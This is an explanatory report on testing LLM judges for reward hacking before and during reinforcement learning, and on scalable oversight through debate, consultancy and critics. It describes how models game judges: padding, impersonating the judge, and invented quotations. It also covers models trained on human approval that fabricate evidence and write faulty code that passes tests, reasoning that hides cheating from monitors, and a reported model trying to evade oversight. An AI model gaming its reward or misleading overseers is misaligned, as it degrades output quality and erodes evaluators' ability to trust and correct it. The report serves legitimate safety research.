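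Some apparent exploits are due to luck. In Chen's experiments, one prompt scored 96.7% on the validation cases used to select it and 51.5% on the test set. Suppose a search tries 20 equally good prompts for the tax chatbot on 30 questions each, and the ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. Each prompt's average then has a standard error of 0.18 points, and the best of the 20 will look about 0.34 points better than it is. The tax chatbot's rise from 7.2 to 7.4 is smaller than that, so the company should repeat the comparison on fresh questions before concluding that the judge is flawed.

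Testing an exploit on a second judge is especially useful if the company hasn't yet chosen the judge it will train against. Suppose half of the exploits from a search depend on biases that most judges share, and the other half on quirks of the judge used in the search. Suppose also that exploits of shared biases work on any other judge 90% of the time, and exploits of quirks 10% of the time. An exploit then has a 50% chance of working on the training judge before any further test. That chance rises to 82% if the exploit works on a second judge and falls to 18% if it fails.

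## How can a judge be tested before reinforcement learning from AI feedback?

A company can quickly check whether one known exploit works on the judge it plans to train against. Finding out whether the judge is fit to use in training takes longer, because the company also has to look for exploits nobody has described yet and measure how much they reduce quality. The right test depends partly on how the company turns the judge's verdicts into a reward.

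### How judges supply rewards in 2026

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared learning from a judge's preferences with using its scores as rewards. Both methods are still in use. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained summarization models with DPO, using GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI uses judges' scores in the reward in at least some of its training. These judges are LLMs that read a transcript of the model's work and score it.

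Many recent training runs use rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s₁ to s_K are the judge's scores on the K criteria and the weights w reflect their importance. Suppose a tax rubric gives 3 points for stating the deadline, 2 for the penalty and 1 for plain language. An explanation that gives the penalty in plain language but omits the deadline earns 3 of the 6 points. *RubricArmor* weights all criteria equally, so the same explanation would earn two thirds of the reward.

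Language models often write the rubrics too. *ActReview* (2026) trains a model to write peer reviews of research papers. For each training example, GPT-5.4 reads reference reviews and several of the model's own attempts, then writes a rubric that stays frozen during training. This rubric can specify which experiment is missing, while a generic one might reward any request for "additional experiments". In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also writes the rubrics. A test before training would therefore cover only the first version of the reward, and the company would have to repeat it as the rubrics change.

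### The judge, the policy and the gold measure

Before testing, the company should settle on the judge, including its prompt template and scoring code, and the policy, including the prompt it will use in training. It should also set the training budget, because training with a larger budget is likely to turn up rarer exploits.

The company also needs a gold measure that doesn't share the judge's errors. For the tax chatbot, this could be a blind rating by advisers who didn't help write the rubric. A second LLM would be cheaper but may be a poor substitute. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared two learned evaluators from different model families as stand-ins for true quality. The evaluators' rankings agreed moderately on school maths problems (rank correlation 0.42) but not on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

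Human ratings are noisy, and Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in a gold measure can't be distinguished from an error that every judge shares. Suppose the tax judge's errors have a variance of 0.5 and an adviser's ratings contain random noise with a variance of 1. The difference between their ratings has a variance of 1.5, which makes the judge look much worse than it is. With two advisers, the company can subtract each adviser's ratings from the judge's and take the covariance of the two sets of differences. The advisers' noise averages out, leaving 0.5. This works only if the advisers' errors are independent, so it fails when both overlook the same mistake.

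### Can the judge choose between answers to one question?

GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so the judge has to rank those answers well. Detecting that some questions generally get better answers than others doesn't help.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But when Landesberg used the ratings to pick the best of each four, the judge achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain. This figure, called recovery, is

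(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks averaged 6.0 and the best answers averaged 7.0, the judge's picks would average 6.21.

Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. These figures imply that ranking answers to the same prompt contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation. The judge used about 20 different ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

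Asking the judge to compare answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a limit on the judge's tokens, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer. The company therefore has to test the format it will use in training.

The judge should also be tested on answers from the policy it will train. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. In a pilot where all the answers to a prompt came from one model, the setup closest to training, recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

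In a smaller comparison of five judges, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Ranking the judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. So overall correlation may still help a company choose between judges, even though it exaggerates how useful each one is.

Landesberg ran no training, and low recovery alone isn't evidence of an exploit. A judge that chose at random would have a recovery of zero, and training against it would waste money without pushing the policy in any consistent direction. The company has more reason to worry if the judge's picks get worse as it has more answers to choose from.

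### A ladder of optimizers

To look for this, the company can apply several optimizers to the same judge and measure real quality each time. It first samples 64 explanations from the chatbot for each of 400 tax questions. One of the 64 serves as the plain sample. The judge then picks the best of the first 4, of the first 16 and of all 64. Reusing the samples saves money and makes the results comparable.

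The company then runs two prompt searches, both of which keep the prompts that the judge scores highest. In the search for quality, the company tells the reflecting model to make the explanations clearer, which shows what the company might get by accident. In the search for score, it tells the model to raise the judge's rating by any means, in order to look for the worst that a prompt can do.

The last step is a short reinforcement learning run on a small model, which needn't cost much. *Autorubric* (2026) reports 50 training steps with Qwen3-4B and a Gemini 3 Flash judge for about $12 in judge calls. The judge graded about 12,800 answers, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers to each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Since the proxy reward itself fell, the decline wasn't overoptimization and may have been ordinary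 instability. A short run can end before an exploit appears, since the formatting habit Su reported took more than 400 steps to emerge.

For each optimizer, the company records the judge's average rating, the advisers' average rating and the share of explanations that contain an exploit. Advisers can count exploits they recognize, such as padding. For exploits that are harder to spot, Akter and colleagues propose a stress test. They make five rewrites of an output that change only its formatting and five that change only its content. If the formatting changes account for most of the combined drop in score, they flag the output as gaming.

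The test is useful for screening but makes many mistakes. Akter and colleagues report an overall precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%, but these match the figures for the best of their eight combinations of task and judge. The eight average about 72% and 76%, so the test would miss roughly a quarter of the gamed outputs. Some of the content changes are only paraphrases, which should not change quality, so a drop in score after one may reflect the judge's bias toward certain wording.

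### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The judge and the advisers both rate explanations from 1 to 10.

| Optimizer | Judge's rating | Advisers' rating | Padded explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4% |
| Best of 4 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Best of 16 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 22% |
| Best of 64 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 41% |
| Prompt search for quality | 8.5 | 6.1 | 45% |
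| Prompt search for score | 9.0 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Short training run, small model | 9.1 | 5.5 | 93% |

The judge's rating rises in every row, but the advisers' rating peaks at best-of-4 and falls by 0.2 points in the third row. The company should check that this fall isn't noise. If the difference between the advisers' two ratings for a question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average difference over 400 questions has a standard error of 0.075. The 95% interval for the fall then runs from about 0.05 to 0.35 points. With only 50 questions, the standard error would be 0.21, and the company couldn't tell whether quality had fallen.

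The small model needs its own baseline, because it probably writes worse explanations than the chatbot even before training. Suppose its plain samples scored 6.8 with the judge and 6.0 with the advisers. Training would then account for 0.5 of the 0.9 points by which the advisers' rating falls between the first and last rows of the table.

The company should not start the planned run with this judge. The best-of-16 result alone justifies the delay, because the chatbot wrote every explanation in it under its ordinary prompt. Padded explanations that the judge overrates are already common enough for training to reinforce, and the advisers consider the judge's top picks from 16 worse than its picks from a smaller group. If quality had fallen only in the search for high-scoring explanations, the company would first need to check whether the chatbot ever writes such explanations under its training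 prompt.

The table doesn't show that full training would lower quality by 0.9 points, or at which step quality would peak. Best-of-4 doesn't correspond to any particular number of updates, and the small model may learn different exploits than the large one does. The company also can't conclude that a judge whose picks didn't get worse until best-of-64 would be safer to train against, because nobody has shown that judges rank in the same order under best-of-n selection and training.

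If the advisers' rating had instead risen in every row, the company could reasonably start training while continuing to measure quality. It still couldn't call the judge safe, because the test could have missed rare exploits.

In August 2026, OpenAI took a similar step because of cyber risks, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

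### Using several judges

An obvious fix is to average the scores of several judges, so that a policy can't succeed by fooling only one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested this with reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles did better than individual models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But even those ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same errors. Later researchers tried to reduce the compute ensembles need or to make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their weights, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one.

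Afrin and Shihab explain how much an ensemble can help. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. For five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.7, and at that correlation even a huge panel is worth no more than 2. In one of their tests, a panel of four learned evaluators was worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned evaluator, whose noise makes the panel's errors look more alike than they are.

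Searching over more candidates can cancel the benefit of a panel. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality. Apart from a constant offset, the bound is √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error and K is the number of candidates. A panel equivalent to 1.5 judges has two thirds of a single judge's variance. Going from 16 candidates to 64 multiplies ln K by 1.5, which returns the bound to its value for a single judge with 16 candidates. This is only an upper bound, so real panels may do better.

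Their experiment on school maths problems also found a modest benefit from using panels of judges. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each panel picked the answer it rated best. A panel of five picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge. The panel reduced the exaggeration in the scores more clearly than it improved the answers. The test detected no gain from combining the five judges' scores in more elaborate ways than a plain average.

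Agreement among judges can't show that they are right. Suppose three LLM judges grading tax explanations each give padded ones an extra point. Their scores would be the same if padding really improved explanations by one point, so only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. A company that sends explanations to a tax adviser only when the judges disagree would never send these padded ones.

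These results also assume that the judges' errors stay within the same limits as the search adapts to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab say this assumption can fail in full policy training. Their own DPO experiment, with three runs, was too small to show whether the method helped.

### Correcting the judge and searching again

The company can also correct the judge. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model examines outputs from training, identifies the flaw in the rubric that might encourage an unwanted behaviour, and recommends changes such as a penalty. One set of criteria can be changed, while another stays fixed. However, Wahi's rubric revisions did little to improve a judge's accuracy, so a better-written rubric doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate.

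Retraining the judge on exploits can go further than changing its instructions. For the tax judge, the company could take padded explanations from every row of the table, trim them without removing useful content, and have advisers rate both versions. It could then fine-tune the judge on these pairs. But if the advisers always prefer the shorter version, the judge may learn to prefer short explanations, and a model trained against it could raise its score by leaving out exceptions to the rules. The company therefore also needs pairs in which the longer explanation is better because it contains something the taxpayer needs to know.

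Hardening a judge in this general sense can reduce gaming without eliminating it. In experiments by Akter and colleagues, a hardened judge lowered the share of gamed outputs from 19.2% to 12.4%.

Testing the corrected judge only on the old exploit would miss whichever exploit now raises its rating the most. Suppose the original tax judge added 0.5 points for padding and 0.4 for citing irrelevant sections of the tax code. The search might have settled on padding because it added more points. Retraining removes the padding bonus, and the saved padded explanations now get fair ratings. But a new search finds the irrelevant citations, and the judge's rating climbs again while the advisers' rating falls. The correction may also have created a new flaw, such as a preference for short answers.

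The exploit may even be an earlier one in a different form. When Liu, Mou and colleagues added rules against loopholes in SocioHack, later plans often used the same trick in different words. A judge trained on explanations padded with summaries might still overrate explanations padded with examples.

The company should therefore run the whole ladder again. The prompt searches should start from the original prompt, not the old winner, and use new questions. The company should also set aside some adviser ratings that it never uses to correct the judge. Otherwise, it could be testing the judge on examples the judge has already learned.

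Several fresh searches are better than one. In the illustration from the first section, a 29% chance of a flaw remained after one search found nothing. Three such searches would lower this to 6% if each were independently likely to miss the flaw. They probably aren't independent, because every prompt search will miss an exploit that no instruction can produce. That is a reason to repeat the training run as well.

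### Monitoring during the run

Most of the training happens after the ladder ends, so the company has to keep measuring quality. It could have a second judge, from a different model family, rate the policy's answers at regular checkpoints without contributing to the reward. Ideally, the company wouldn't use those ratings to choose the final model either, because releasing the highest-rated of ten checkpoints, for example, would weakly optimize against the second judge. The second judge can also share the first one's blind spots, as GPT-4.1 did with the Llama policy trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

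People therefore need to read some of the outputs. A reader would need to check about 300 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1% of all outputs. But exploits tend to be more common among the outputs the judge scores highest. If every output with the exploit is in the top-scoring 5%, they make up a fifth of that group, and reading 14 chosen at random from it gives the same chance. The company still needs random samples of all outputs to estimate average quality.

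Akter and colleagues tracked the correlation between judges' scores and human ratings while they trained summarization models. Over ten checkpoints, it fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and from 0.79 to 0.58 for Llama-3-70B. Their detector gave a warning at the fourth checkpoint for GPT-4 and the third for Llama-3-70B. Across their experiments, the median warning came three checkpoints before people could notice the decline. They say monitoring needs no human labels after an initial calibration, but it is hard to see how a company could track this correlation without new human ratings.

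The correlation can also fall because outputs vary less in quality, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose the judge's rating is the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across outputs, the correlation is 0.89. If training improves the worst explanations and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.5 points, the correlation drops to 0.71. The company should therefore also check whether average human ratings are falling.

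A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that doesn't. But if the grader that sets the reward also reads the reasoning, training can favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. The model might then keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

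On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalize attempts to hack the training environment, and tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested.

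OpenAI accidentally broke the first of these rules in some of its recent training, where graders could read the model's reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough optimization of this kind would cause a loss. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. If the company discards every output the monitor flags, the policy can learn to avoid flags instead of exploits. The flags should go to a person who can pause the run and investigate. Reasoning may also become less informative for other reasons. TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

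The company should decide before the run when it will stop training. For the tax chatbot, it could pause training if the advisers' average rating is at least 0.2 points below its highest value so far at two checkpoints in a row. Requiring two checkpoints makes a false alarm less likely but delays the pause after a real decline begins, so the checkpoints need to be close together.

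## What does prompt-level gaming tell us about scalable oversight?

The tests in the previous section depend on tax advisers who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose the company wants its chatbot to plan the tax affairs of firms that operate in thirty countries, and no adviser can check a whole plan. An LLM judge will still rate the plans, so training can go ahead, but the company no longer has a gold reward to reveal overoptimization. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor, a person or a model, can judge such work reliably.

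Researchers can't score an oversight method on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions with known answers and handicap the judge, either by hiding a text that the other models can read or by choosing a less capable model. They have to assume that the results carry over to work that really is beyond the judge's ability.

### Debate, consultancy and prover-verifier training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other. Two models receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. As OpenAI explained in a summary of the idea, if the full reasoning is too long to show a person, the models can narrow the argument to ever simpler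 factual disputes until they reach a claim that the judge can check. For example, one model might object that a tax plan covering thirty countries relies on an Irish office that doesn't exist. An adviser can look for the office's lease without understanding the plan for the other twenty-nine countries. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie.

In consultancy, researchers assign a single model an answer to argue for, and the answer is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the model for a few rounds before choosing an answer. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, but it also resembles everyday use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person using a chatbot often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

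A judge that tends to agree does badly in consultancy whatever the model writes. If it accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, its accuracy is

(a + 1 − b)/2

Suppose a judge hears from a single adviser who is right half the time, and agrees with it 90% of the time. Even if the judge agrees whenever the adviser is right, it must also agree at least 80% of the time when the adviser is wrong, so its accuracy is at most 60%. In a debate the judge can't agree with both sides, so a tendency to agree matters much less.

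In prover-verifier training, models called provers write solutions for a small verifier to evaluate, and over repeated rounds they learn to write solutions the verifier can follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says this method optimizes for legible reasoning, not true conclusions. For example, a tax plan can be easy to follow and still rely on a repealed rule.

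### Making debaters stronger by search

Early debate experiments made debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, and later experiments trained the debaters. We can therefore compare the two sets of results to test whether optimizing against a judge without training predicts the effect of training.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The judge chose between two answers. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words, and a tool marked whether their quotations came from the story. To strengthen a debater, the researchers used best-of-n, with another model picking the argument that the judge would probably find most persuasive.

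With the best of 16 arguments, LLM judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%.

As weak selection made debaters more persuasive, LLM judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent did. As the same selection made consultants, who argue without an opponent, more persuasive, the judges became less accurate.

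*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including six where the judge could see all the information. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine. But on those six, weaker judges did about as well by answering the question themselves. Best-of-n selection had little effect, and stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly.

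The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was then equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so training on the judge's verdicts could have reinforced the consultant's mistakes. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but was slightly less accurate on right ones.

### Making debaters stronger by training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that training debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas an early attempt that Anthropic described in 2023 brought no significant gain. They had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters write two speeches at each turn, played out the debate from both, and used a version of DPO to make the more successful speech more likely. They had first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo,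 on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with consultants by default.

This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on the same kind of story questions. Training consultants to be more convincing had no clear effect on accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with consultancy, averaged over the stages of training.

Rebuttals contributed little to that difference. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. The judge probably benefited more from reading both sides than from reading their responses to each other.

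After training, the debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants became repetitive. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. It agreed almost perfectly with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

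*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used full reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model both to solve hard maths problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker Gemini model with fixed weights read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

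Without a critic, training led to overoptimization. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the accuracy of the solutions fell after an early peak. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solver's outputs contained text written as if by another participant, such as the judge. This trick resembles the fake assessments with which an 8-billion-parameter policy had misled much larger judges.

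With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. This compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a company without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The main result from best-of-n therefore held after training. With an opponent, judges became more accurate in one training study and stayed reliable for longer in the other. The result without an opponent held less consistently. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning made judges worse, but Arnesen and colleagues found no clear change, perhaps because they had already corrected their judge's tendency to agree.

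Debate training also taught the critic to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Khan and colleagues had noticed the same bias without training any models, and had limited the length of arguments because of it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues restrained the critic with limits of up to 150 words, although this left it less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

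### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes people worse judges. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. The reward came from automated substitutes for human approval. For the questions, these were reward models fitted to people's judgements, and for each program, they were its two simplest tests. After training, people had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

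After training, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct hardly rose. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. On questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another, which is worse than guessing. The models had learned to fabricate or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

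The exploits that worked on an automatic proxy also worked on people who had played no part in training. This is a problem for a company that hopes its advisers will notice what its judge misses. But the evaluators worked under time pressure, and experts with a whole day might have found many more of the errors.

Later experiments suggest that an opponent can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about little-known scientific topics before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. Even after the debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected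 from guessing between two answers.

LLM judges benefited less consistently from debate in the same study. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that might be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that truth will keep its advantage. When people were unsure of an answer, LLMs persuaded them of a false one as well as a true one. Arguing for the truth also helped LLMs less than it helped humans, possibly because the LLMs were more persuasive in general. The persuaders had no opponent in these conversations, so a debate might restore some of truth's advantage.

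### Does a lone judge's failure carry over?

Suppose a prompt search fools the company's judge on simple explanations that advisers can check. A pessimist would conclude that the judge is certain to fail on the thirty-country plans, because a stronger chatbot will write them and its mistakes will be harder to see. Wen and colleagues' results support this view, as does a further test by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words, and without a critic, the solver learned to exploit it even faster.

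In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how a growing capability gap affects oversight. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games. They considered a process in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated the chance of success at 9.4% in a war game, 10.0% in a search for backdoors in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. All four figures were lower for stronger systems.

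These estimates support the pessimistic view that oversight gets harder as the overseen system improves. However, they differ widely between the four games at the same capability gap, which suggests that capability alone doesn't decide the outcome. Khan and colleagues' results also suggest this, since making a model more persuasive had opposite effects on the judge's accuracy depending on whether the model had an opponent.

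An optimist might therefore dismiss the prompt search altogether, because the company can add an opponent, critiques, and tools such as a quotation checker, so it won't use the judge alone on difficult plans. The best evidence for this view also comes from the weakened judge. When the solver could answer the critique, training with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique.

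But the judge still makes the decision in all of these protocols, so participants can still exploit its flaws. For example, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length, although the solver did not. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic also invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues used would presumably have caught those, but it wouldn't catch a false claim about Irish tax law.

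A critic may also fail to help. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic's arguments improved the judge's verdicts, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than in consultancy. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company can measure both conditions before training, though not by gaming the judge alone.

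The optimist is right that a lone judge's failure doesn't show how well the whole protocol will work. But the company should assume the flaw will persist, and ask whether another participant could expose it. A critic can easily point out padding, but if neither the critic nor the judge knows that Ireland has changed a rule, a debate about the plan won't reveal the mistake. We can't tell from the existing training experiments how often this would happen, because they used questions with known answers.

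### Testing every participant

The ladder of optimizers in the previous section strengthens only the answer. A test of debate also has to strengthen the critic and any rebuttal. In the following example, with invented numbers, the judge gives the probability that each of two tax plans is sound.

| What the judge reads | Sound plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The plan and an ordinary critique | 0.70 | 0.40 |
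| The plan and a critique optimized to win | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Optimizing against the judge alone selects the flawed plan. With an ordinary critique, the same optimization selects the sound plan, and a company that stopped testing there would think debate had solved the problem. The last row shows that a more persuasive critic can discredit the sound plan so thoroughly that the optimization selects the flawed one again.

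The research group Arcadia Alignment ran a test of this kind in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The researchers worked backwards through the judge's scores, favouring the rebuttals that most helped the solver, then the critiques that most hurt it, and then the solutions that scored best against those critiques and rebuttals. They could strengthen one player at a time by giving it more candidates to choose from. Each problem took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

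On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone produced less accurate solutions, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference. A company might conclude from this that it doesn't need to train its critic.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they trained the solver. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, possibly because a solver in training can keep adapting until it finds mistakes that a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that it may have put the solver under too little pressure for the benefit of a stronger critic to show. Its method also treats each problem separately, so it can't show a solver learning a trick that works on many problems.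 The best-of-n results correctly predicted that a critic would help, but they may have been wrong about which critic the company needs.

Prompt search could apply more pressure. The company would optimize the critic's instructions against the judge while keeping the planner's fixed, then optimize the planner's against the new critic, and keep alternating. Each search should reward winning, even if the critic's original instructions ask for honesty. In one of their prompts, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because it got more reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

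The judge's scores can't show whether such a test has gone wrong. The planner and the critic share a fixed total score, so if both learn to exploit the judge, each may still win half the time while the verdicts become worthless. The company therefore needs some plans whose quality it knows. It could take plans for two countries, which its advisers can check, and plant an error in half of the plans. It should then measure separately how often the winning plan is sound and how often the judge's verdict is correct. Wells and colleagues showed in an experiment that solutions can improve even as a critic learns to mislead the judge.
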